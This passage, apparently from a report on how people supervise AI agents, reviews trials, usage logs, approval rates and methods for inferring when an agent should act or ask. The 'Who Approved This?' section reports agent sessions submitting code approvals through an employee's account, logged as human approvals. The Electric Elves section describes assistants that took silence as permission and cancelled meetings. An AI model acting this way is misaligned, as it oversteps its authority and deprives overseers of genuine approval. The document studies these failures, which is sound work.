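The students wanted more say over the agent's actions, but that does not always improve the outcome. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Its agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

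The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and the last could do neither. Everyone received a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

Involvement had no significant effect on trust in the agent. It also did not help people calibrate their trust, which means trusting plans and results that are right and distrusting those that are wrong. In three of the tasks, the agent's original plan was flawed. Among people who could not edit these plans, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task and group. People who could edit them were little better at judging the final version. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

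| People could control | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Neither the plan nor the actions | 54% |
| The actions | 53% |
| The plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These differences are not statistically significant, and the averages combine opposite effects in different tasks. The plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, so the agent always failed when people could not edit the plan. When they could, 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded, so most people still missed the problem or failed to fix it. The plan for setting the alarm was already perfect, so editing could only make it worse, and the success rate fell from 95% and 89% in the two groups without editing to 75% and 82% in the groups with it. Control over actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. About 22% of attempts succeeded with this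 control and about 5% without it.

People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans. People who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Lower confidence would be useful if it made people better at spotting mistakes, but here their judgement did not improve.

The success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. Even when the plans were high-quality, a third ended in a wrong result. A more capable agent would leave people fewer mistakes to correct, so their edits would more often do harm. It might also write more convincing plans, making the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

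Nobody in this trial chose how involved to be, so it cannot show who wanted which arrangement. It is still relevant to the translator. If she wants to see every reply to catch mistakes, and not just because she likes being in charge, she should find out how many she catches before she settles on that preference.

### Robots and the user's own behaviour

Earlier research on assistive robots also suggests that people do not always want a machine to act as autonomously as it can. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) studied what people with mobility impairments wanted from a robot that feeds them. Participants' ratings suggested that those with milder limitations expected more of the robot, perhaps because they could do more for themselves. Karim (2023) cites several studies of feeding robots in which participants did not always prefer full autonomy.

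People may prefer control even when it takes more work. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a small trial in which patients used an assistive robot for everyday tasks, either steering it themselves or letting it act automatically. The patients preferred steering, although it took more commands and the time taken did not differ significantly. Choosing the mode that needed fewer commands would therefore have gone against their preference.

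*Cyber Human Interaction* also reports that users' satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they steered the robot themselves, but fell sharply when the robot made errors on its own. A robot that perfectly copied a user's steering, including her mistakes, could therefore leave her less satisfied than steering it herself would.

The same problem could arise for an email agent that learns by imitation. The translator may send her own replies without rereading them, yet want the agent to show her every draft. She may also be curt with clients when she is busy, but be horrified if an agent learned this from her old mail. How she behaves under pressure, when she can use her own judgement and apologise afterwards, does not show how she wants an agent to behave on her behalf.

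### What an hour with invented data leaves out

Short trials are least informative about rare mistakes. Suppose the translator's agent seriously offends a client once in every 500 replies. A participant who sees ten replies has about a 2% chance of seeing this happen. If 20 participants see 200 replies between them, the chance that any of them sees it is still only about 33%. A trial without planned errors would therefore probably make the agent look safer than it is.

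Planting errors creates the opposite problem. In the Apple trial, the hidden researcher made the agent fail in two of the six tasks. That was a sensible way to find out how people respond to failure, but few people would keep using an agent that failed so often. After such a session, participants are describing what they want from an unreliable agent.

Using invented data also removes the social consequences. The students' email went to a test account, so it could not annoy a professor. Pochampally, An and Chen think real email would make regret stronger, and they are probably right about the first few messages. But the students had no real inbox to clear, so the trial could not show how much they would let the agent do without their approval to save an hour a day.

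Participants in a trial are probably also unusually attentive. They have one agent to watch, a researcher who wants their opinion and no clients interrupting them, so they probably read drafts more carefully than they would on a busy workday.

A trial of several weeks on the translator's own mail could address some of this, especially if the agent held each reply for ten minutes so that she could stop it. But her clients would become part of the experiment and should know about it. Even several weeks may be too short to show how her wishes change with experience. To study that, researchers need the usage records of deployed agents.

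## Usage records from deployed agents

A usage record, or log, is an automatic record of what an agent and its user did. Unlike short trials, logs cover ordinary work with real consequences. A provider can also study logs from hundreds of thousands of people over several months. But logs don't include the reasons for people's actions, so they can show only revealed preferences.

### Six traces and their other explanations

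| What the translator does | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a draft | She is happy for the agent to send replies like this | She did not read it |
| Turns on auto-approve | She wants fewer approval prompts | She had a deadline that day |
| Interrupts the agent | She wants more say over this kind of task | The agent was slow, or she remembered a detail |
| Lets it run for an hour | She trusts it to work alone | It was waiting for another system |
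| Undoes an action, such as moving a meeting | The agent went further than she wanted | The client changed his mind |
| Abandons a task | She does not want an agent to do this work | The agent couldn't do it, or she settled the matter by phone |

Run length is probably the weakest of these signs, because a long run doesn't necessarily show that anyone trusted the agent with hours of work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes a small sample of the longest runs by coding agents at companies that use Jellyfish's analytics. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing process to finish. Another was just checking something every ten minutes.

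### Anthropic's study of auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions from two sources.

One source was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. It divided them into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The other source was the interface companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could see only individual actions there, such as running a program or sending a message, because it had no reliable way to link them into sessions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations, so they used Claude to classify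 the data.

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Both results cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

Anthropic also reports that the longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

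Only about half of the actions in the second source were software engineering. Some of the other agents sent meeting reminders or watched an inbox for urgent messages, as the translator's might. Claude rated both kinds as highly autonomous and low in risk. But the businesses that built these agents decided how they would work, and their users may have had no say. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The records therefore contain very little about the decision that matters most to the translator.

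Anthropic acknowledges that the data come from one provider and a few months, and that the strongest findings come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, which makes supervision unusually easy. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's classifications may be wrong. In checks, Claude sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when nobody was involved, so Anthropic treats its estimate that people were involved in 73% of actions as an upper bound.

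### Why both can rise together

A user with approval prompts can stop a bad action by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Under auto-approve, interrupting is the main way to step in. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends as a shift from checking every action beforehand to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. It would be consistent for the translator to turn on auto-approve and then stop the agent twice a day.

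The change of setting probably does not explain the whole rise, though. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate in auto-approve sessions and at another in all other sessions, and both kinds of session have equally many turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approve grows from 20% to 40% of sessions, the two rates would have to be 21% and 1%:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

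Such a large gap is hard to believe, so some of the increase probably has other causes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in and may take on harder tasks that need more input.

Few interruptions directly express a preference about autonomy. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, it found that in 32% the user was adding missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, which is the closest of the listed reasons to a preference about how to divide work between user and agent.

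### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). It also attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

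On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. With a similar split, the translator would decide which clients can have a Friday meeting, and the agent would pick the hour and write the message. An autonomy scale that measures only how much the agent does would not capture this division.

It is less clear that people want to do the planning and leave execution to the agent. Every session starts with the user's prompt, which nearly always contains some planning. The user also knows what she needs, and Claude can find the right file faster than she can. She may leave execution to the agent because she prefers to or because she couldn't do it herself.

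The results on expertise are similarly ambiguous, and don't clearly show that people grant more autonomy as they become more competent. Claude rated how well the user in each transcript understood the task, on a five-point scale. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve, or 140% more. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step on the scale was associated with only 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects what experts work on and which models they use.

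### Other coding agents and other kinds of work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with eight coding agents from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, so the dataset is mainly an independent check on the same product. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure once it had finished, so counting only interruptions will miss most of their objections.

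The two studies disagree on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The studies covered different users and months, and may also have counted differently. Comparing products is even harder. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in one mode of the coding tool Cursor lead to an interruption, but there the software interrupts the user.

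The programmers also deleted about 30% of the code that agents produced, and only 59% of it ended up in the version they saved. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in any form, so most deletions were real rejections. Deletions are some evidence of the code's quality, but little evidence of whether the programmer wished the agent had asked first. The translator might throw away a third of the agent's drafts and still want a draft for every email.

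Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of coding agent adoption, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The larger gap is therefore in records of agents' non-coding work. The best source on that work is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, which people also use for documents, data analysis and communication. Most of the study's researchers work at OpenAI.

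In the sampled usage records, people handed over larger tasks over time. A language model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of the sampled users on personal accounts sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

This measure can rise even if the typical request gets no larger, because people who send more requests have more chances to send a large one. If 1% of everyone's requests were that large, someone who sent two a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sent 30 would have a 26% chance. The share of all requests that are large would be a better sign of growing willingness to delegate.

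Most Codex users outside OpenAI still worked with one agent at a time. In a week in June, 64% of those on personal accounts and 67% of those in other organisations never ran two at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's staff. Staff have unlimited use, and the company ran training sessions to encourage it, so those who delegate more each month may be following their employer's wishes as much as their own.

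The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex study comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. The same is true of Anthropic's figures. The Codex study also describes what people delegate but not how often they approve or refuse an action, so it cannot show whether office workers want approval prompts more than programmers do.

### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic is concerned about approval fatigue, in which people have to approve so much that they stop paying attention to what they approve, though the high rates could also mean that people do not need the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that research on browser warnings found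 a similar effect, in which repeated exposure can reduce attention.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether a user is paying attention. A hypothetical careful user might approve 98% of good requests and 10% of bad ones, while an inattentive user approves 98% of both. If bad requests are rare, the two users will have nearly the same overall approval rate.

Suppose an observer sees one of them approve 200 good requests in a row. The chance of this is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, for either user, so the approvals give the observer no reason to favour either explanation, and neither would another thousand.

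One bad request is much more informative. The inattentive user approves it with 98% probability and the careful user with 10%, so an approval favours inattention by 0.98/0.10, or 9.8 to 1. If the observer initially thought both were equally likely, she should be about 91% sure that the user is inattentive after seeing the approval. If she knew beforehand that only one user in five was inattentive, she should be about 71% sure. A refusal would be stronger evidence that the user is careful, at 0.90/0.02, or 45 to 1.

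The overall approval rate covers both good and bad requests, and usually nobody has recorded which were which. If one request in a hundred is bad, the careful user approves 97.1% of all requests and the inattentive one 98%. If about one in 18 were bad, the careful user's rate would be 93%. Both published figures are therefore compatible with careful users and an agent that mostly makes sensible requests.

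To learn more, researchers need requests they know to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. With the invented approval rates, this would mean about 13% of them behaved like the careful user and the rest like the inattentive one.

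Testers also seemed to pay less attention as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. People who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50.

The result probably overstates how inattentive ordinary users are. The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so a mistake would not have harmed them. Anthropic also published the result in a post promoting a feature that replaces most approval prompts. Still, 86% is a very high approval rate for a clearly dangerous command, and real users would have to be far more careful than the testers for their approvals to mean much.

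People do seem to pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interruptions came just after the agent presented a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions. The software may log some rejected plans as interruptions, so the two figures may partly count the same behaviour. But they also fit the finding that people make most of the planning decisions. The translator who clicks through thirty drafts may still want to be asked how the agent should reschedule a whole week.

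A logged approval may not have come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where coding agents worked through employees' own accounts. In one phase, an agent session submitted every approval that the author's account gave to a colleague's code, and the platform recorded each one exactly as if the author had given it personally. Agents gave the required approval for 71 changes to the main version of the code.

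### People who leave the data

Logs cover only people who use the agent. If the translator's agent embarrasses her in the first week and she cancels, later months of data won't include her objection. This selection effect means that the people who remain differ from those who started.

Selection alone could produce the rise in auto-approve in Anthropic's data. For example, 20 of 100 new users might use auto-approve and 80 keep the prompts, with nobody ever changing the setting. People who find the prompts tedious or distrust the agent are more likely to leave, so after some months 10 of the 20 might remain and 15 of the 80. If they all have equally many sessions, auto-approve would have gone from 20% to 40% of sessions (10 out of 25).

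The most experienced users in Anthropic's study were unusual. Anyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared on 18 February had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. The best way to check whether users changed their behaviour with experience would be to look at the first 50 sessions of those who reached 750. If they used auto-approve in 20% of those early sessions, their behaviour changed, but if they already used it in 40%, the rise came from other users leaving.

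The 93% and 97% approval figures describe only sessions in which prompts still appeared, because someone who turns on auto-approve is no longer asked to approve actions. The June study also left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Users have probably delegated the most in those sessions.

Usage records are particularly likely to miss abandoned tasks. The SWE-chat data include a session only if the programmer saves some work from it, so a session that someone gives up on may be missing. Baumann and colleagues gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6. Pooling more public logs does not solve the problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions, but all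 of them come from people who made their logs public.

Anthropic's records include abandoned sessions. In June it reported that novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. If such novices stopped using the product, the remaining users would look more skilled and more comfortable with agents. A provider could correct some of this bias by asking people who cancel what they disliked, if enough of them reply.

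### Harder tasks and new versions

A user's behaviour can also change because their tasks have changed. Suppose the translator interrupts the agent on 2% of meeting confirmations and 10% of complaints. In March, nine tasks in ten are confirmations and the rest are complaints, so she interrupts 2.8% of the time. By June, half are complaints, and the rate is 6%. She still wants the same amount of control over each kind of task, but someone who saw only the overall rates would think she had become more cautious.

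Task difficulty can also reduce supervision. In Anthropic's data on agents built by other companies, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. People are unlikely to care less about complex work. Anthropic's first explanation is that nobody can approve every step when a task has hundreds. The lower figure may therefore reflect what is practical, and users might prefer more control if it took less effort.

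Anthropic found that fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Any trend in interruptions or approvals over those months therefore reflects this change in tasks as well as changes in what people want.

Product changes can also alter usage records. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began switching new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans to a mode that skips most approval prompts, unless users or their administrators had set another default. Approvals per session presumably fell sharply that week without any sudden change in users' preferences. Anthropic similarly says of its February study that some of the move to auto-approve may have been users adjusting the product to a preference they already had, since Claude Code then asked for approval by default.

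A change in the sample can look like an improvement in the agents' work. Between the April and September releases of the SWE-chat data, the share of agents' code that programmers kept rose from 44% to 59%. The agents may have improved, or programmers may have become less critical. But the sample also changed, as the number of code projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

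Researchers can reduce these problems by following the same people on the same kind of task and comparing only sessions with the same version of the product. For example, they could compare how the translator handles routine confirmations from regular clients in March and in June. If she stops checking them while the agent, the settings and the clients stay the same, her preference has probably changed, unless she has stopped paying attention. To help tell the two apart, researchers could include a few deliberately wrong drafts, which the software would not send even if she approved them.

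## Inferring a user's settings from choices and corrections

An agent can also use a single user's records to adjust its settings to suit her. If the translator approves every meeting confirmation but rewrites every reply to a complaint, the agent could start sending confirmations without asking and keep checking with her before it replies to complaints. To do this well, it needs a rule for when to ask and a way to estimate the rule's numbers from her choices and corrections.

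### When to act and when to ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her whether she did, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz's principle is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

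A simplified version needs only three numbers. Suppose the agent has drafted a reply, and the probability that the translator wants it sent is *p*. An approval prompt costs her *c* in time and distraction, and always catches a reply she does not want. An unwanted reply that goes out costs her *L*. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, while asking always costs *c*. The agent should act alone when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

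*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

With *c* = 1, a reply about fees might have *L* = 50, which gives a threshold of 0.98. An entry in the translator's private calendar, which she can easily move, might have *L* = 2, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. An agent that is 95% sure in both cases should ask about the reply but make the entry without asking. The same user can therefore want very different levels of autonomy for different actions, even if her attitude to the agent never changes.

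The simplified rule leaves out LookOut's option of doing nothing. If a wanted reply is worth 5 to the translator, prompting is better than doing nothing only when *p* is above 0.2. For *L* = 50, the agent should then do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.98, and act alone when it is above 0.98.

It is hard to check whether an agent meets a high threshold. An agent that gets one reply in 20 wrong still has about an 8% chance of writing 50 good ones in a row, so 50 approvals without a correction cannot establish that it is right 98% of the time. The rule also assumes that the translator reads the prompts. If she catches only half of the unwanted replies, asking her prevents half as much damage, and the threshold for *L* = 50 falls to 0.96. Her inattention is therefore a reason to send her fewer prompts, although more mistakes will reach her clients.

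LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly, but few people could say whether their threshold for client email is 0.95 or 0.98. Estimating *c* and *L* separately seems more promising.

### Putting a price on interruptions

How much a prompt disrupts a user depends on what the user is doing when it arrives. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, measured this disruption by how many dollars a person would pay to avoid it. The amount depends on the kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent on-screen alert, and on the person's state at the time. *Bayesphone* also had users put a dollar value on avoiding a ringing phone.

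Software cannot observe the person's state directly, so it estimates the probability of each state and averages the prices, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the translator would pay $1.50 to avoid a prompt while concentrating and $0.25 at other times. If there is a 60% chance that she is concentrating, the expected cost of a prompt is 0.6 × $1.50 + 0.4 × $0.25, or $1.

To train their system, Horvitz and Apacible recorded people working in their offices. The software logged their computer use, their calendar appointments, nearby conversation and whether they were looking at the screen, while a video camera filmed over their shoulders. Afterwards, each person watched the video and marked the periods when an interruption would have had a high, medium or low cost. They could then assign a dollar value to each level for each kind of interruption.

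With about five hours of recordings per person, the software identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. These results probably overstate the software's accuracy. The researchers divided the recordings into two-second slices and set aside a random 15% for testing, so the slice just before a test slice was usually in the training data. Since the first person's level changed only about every 90 seconds, the two slices would nearly always have had the same label. Testing the software on recordings from a different day would have been harder.

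Models trained on one person and tested on the other scored 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on data from three people, including these two, scored 55% and 66%. This is some evidence that other people's data can help, but it does not show how well the model would do for someone it had never observed.

The translator may overstate these prices because they are hypothetical, but the threshold depends only on the ratio *c*/*L*, so overstating both by the same factor doesn't change it. The greater risk is that she overstates one more than the other. Her estimate of *L* is probably less accurate, because she has experienced thousands of interruptions but may never have had an agent insult a client.

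### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California built for its own members. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could delay or cancel meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation, and order lunch. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how Friday first learned when to act alone and why they abandoned that method.

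Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. It learned two decision trees (sets of branching yes-or-no rules) from the answers, one to choose the action and the other to choose whether to ask first.

Early tests went well, but users did not always answer. Friday would then wait indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit, after which Friday went ahead without an answer if the user had not responded within five minutes. The system then made some serious mistakes:

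- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit.

The trees had learned what users chose but not how much harm a wrong choice would do. The time limit made this worse because Friday took silence as permission, even for decisions it had learned to leave to the user. Users took five minutes on average to answer a prompt at their desks, but an hour on a handheld device. If the waiting times follow the exponential pattern that Scerri and colleagues assumed, 37% of prompts at a desk would go unanswered for five minutes, and 92% of those on a handheld device. A user who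 had asked to be consulted would therefore rarely have replied before Friday acted if she was away from her desk.

The replacement was a Markov decision process, a planning method that calculates the best action in each situation by considering what may happen afterwards. The researchers set penalties for keeping people waiting, rescheduling a meeting and contacting the user, and a value for the meeting itself. They also specified how likely the user was to answer from each location. Friday could then plan a sequence, such as asking the user, waiting, and delaying the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came. One long delay usually carried a smaller penalty than many short ones, and the researchers effectively ruled out a fourth delay.

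For the translator, the equivalent of a delay would be a short note to the client, such as "Thanks, I'll confirm this afternoon." That gives her time to answer the prompt and is much less risky than accepting Friday before she answers. The act-or-ask rule leaves out this option because it treats asking as a single step that always gets an answer.

About ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes themselves. None of the four kinds of mistake happened again. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early.

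This is encouraging, but the users worked in the research group that developed the system, and no comparison group used a different method over the same months. The improvement also came partly from relying less on learning, because the researchers supplied the costs that the decision trees had failed to learn from users' answers. Users could add their own constraints, and some prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting alone in certain situations. Written rules like these are probably the best way to handle a preference the user already knows she has, because she does not have to wait for the agent to make the mistake first.

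Some users also began arriving a minute or two early to keep Friday from treating them as late and delaying the meeting. An assistant that learned from their arrival times would have wrongly inferred that they liked to be early.

### Learning from a noisy choice

An agent could also estimate costs such as *L* from the user's choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a general method that treats a person's behaviour as a choice between options. The probability of each choice is proportional to

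exp(β × utility)

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she always picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the logit model used in choice experiments. The agent uses it in reverse, starting from a choice and working out which preferences would make that choice likely.

Suppose the agent thinks the translator's *L* is equally likely to be 50 or 2. Each prompt is a loss of 1 to her, and she would want 90% of the agent's replies sent. She now has to choose between "ask me" and "act alone", and neither is preselected.

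| If her *L* is | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of acting alone | Probability that she chooses "ask me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 1/(1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1/(1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31 |

She chooses "ask me". Because the two values of *L* were equally likely beforehand, the probability that her *L* is 50 is now 0.98/(0.98 + 0.31), or about 76%. If she makes the same choice again in a separate decision, the probability rises to about 91%.

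The result depends on β, which the agent also has to guess. With β = 0.25, her first choice would raise the probability only to 62%, because a careless person might easily have clicked "ask me" by chance. With β = 3, the probability would rise to 92%.

Some choices hardly distinguish the two possibilities. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, the translator would have little reason to want prompts whether her *L* was 50 or 2, so her choice would barely change the estimate. An agent learning her preferences should therefore ask about cases where the possible preferences lead to different answers. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing questions by how much the agent can expect to learn from them. In their simulations, the best approach was to start with demonstrations of the whole task and fine-tune later with comparisons between two options.

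### Why keeping the default means so little

Now suppose "ask me" is the default and 80% of users never open the settings. The other 20% choose as before. After a month, the translator's setting is still "ask me".

If her *L* is 50, the probability of this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.996. If her *L* is 2, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.31, or about 0.86. The agent should be only about 54% sure that her *L* is 50, compared with 76% if she had freely chosen the same setting, because here she has probably never chosen it.

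Watching a user keep a default setting for longer adds little evidence about their preferences. Jeon and colleagues combine observations by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid only if the observations are independent given the person's preferences. Someone who never opens the settings in June will probably not open them in July for the same reason, so a year with the default should not be counted as twelve independent choices.

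The agent learns much more when a user changes the default. If the translator switches to "act alone", the agent should be about 97% sure that her *L* is 2, just as it would be if she had chosen freely. A developer can learn a good deal from users who change a setting but very little from those who don't.

These figures are based on the assumption that people open the settings for reasons unrelated to their preferences, but people who find the prompts annoying are probably more likely to look for a way to turn them off. Keeping the default would then be somewhat better evidence of contentment than the 54% figure implies. How much better depends on whether annoyed users know the setting exists.

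A developer can measure the effect of the default by assigning it at random. Suppose half of new users start with "ask me" and half with "act alone". After a month, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second have "ask me". If the same share of each group opened the settings and made a choice, then 80% of users never chose, and the other 20% split evenly between the two settings. A developer who looked only at the first group would have concluded that 90% of users want to be asked.

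### Corrections and the options behind them

Corrections happen during ordinary work, so they take no extra effort from the user. To interpret them, the agent has to know what else the user could have done. Jeon and colleagues use the example of someone switching off a robot. She could have let it continue, so she presumably preferred the robot stopping there to whatever it was about to do. If the translator stops the agent halfway through a reply to a complaint, the agent can infer that the translator probably preferred it stopping there to finishing that reply.

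An agent's conclusion about what a user wants is less certain when she does nothing. Letting a reply go out is a choice only if she saw it and could have stopped it. An agent that counts every uncorrected reply as approved will become more confident each time she is too busy to look. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot observe which options a person had may assume the wrong ones, and may then draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

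LookOut ran a similar risk because it continued to learn from whether users opened their calendar soon after reading a message. If they did, it stored the message as relevant to scheduling. A user who read "Can we meet on Friday?" and phoned the sender instead of opening the calendar would have given LookOut a misleading example.

The kind of correction a user makes may also indicate her preferences. Someone who switches an agent off when she could have edited its draft may object to the agent handling the message at all. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, software can learn from a user's choice of one form of feedback over another. But this too depends on her knowing the alternatives. If the translator has never noticed the edit button, she may switch the agent off just to fix a spelling mistake.

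### Predicting permissions from earlier answers

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether software can use a few of a person's earlier permission decisions to predict later ones. The researchers asked 205 US adults to imagine training a future personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share to complete a task, such as booking a flight or retrieving tax records. The questions covered eight areas of life, and a quarter of them included data the task did not need.

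For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". The researchers trained their system only on the "always" and "never" answers, and left out participants who gave such answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

A language model predicted each decision from the person's earlier decisions and their age group, education, gender, experience with AI, trust in AI and concern about privacy. It also received predictions from a second system, which looked for people with similar answers. Together they were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone, so the data from other people added little.

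A system that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the decisions were to share. The researchers' system did worse than that, at 66.9%, when they withheld a person's earlier decisions. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had earlier decisions from one to four tasks. A person's own choices are more useful here than their age or general attitude to privacy, which fits the evidence from questionnaires that general traits are a poor guide to specific settings.

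The system wrongly shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, and wrongly withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the person had agreed. These rates are nearly equal, but one error may be much worse than the other. The next table applies the act-or-ask rule's costs to 1,000 such decisions. It assumes that the user always answers prompts correctly, and that wrongly withholding data has a cost of 1 because she then has to approve the sharing herself.

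| Policy | Wrongly shared | Wrongly withheld | Total cost if *L* = 50 | Total cost if *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 307 | 0 | 15,350 | 614 |
| Follow the prediction | 47 | 103 | 2,453 | 197 |
| Ask every time | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Following the system's predictions is by far the best policy when *L* = 2, but when *L* = 50, asking every time leads to less than half the loss, even though the system is right 85% of the time. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether people would be better off with the system.

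A compromise is for the system to act only on its most confident predictions. Wu and colleagues reached 94.4% accuracy this way, but on only 25.9% of decisions, and the user would have to make the rest. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system would make 259 and get about 15 wrong. With *L* = 50, this beats asking every time only if no more than about five of those 15 errors wrongly share data, which can't be determined from the published accuracy.

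The system did worst on some of the most sensitive data. It was right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, and withheld them in 87.5% of the cases where the person had agreed to share. Withholding is the more cautious error, but it would leave users approving the same payments by hand. The system also did badly for people whose answers varied widely between areas of life. It was right 49% of the time for one such person, whereas 12.7% of users received perfect predictions.

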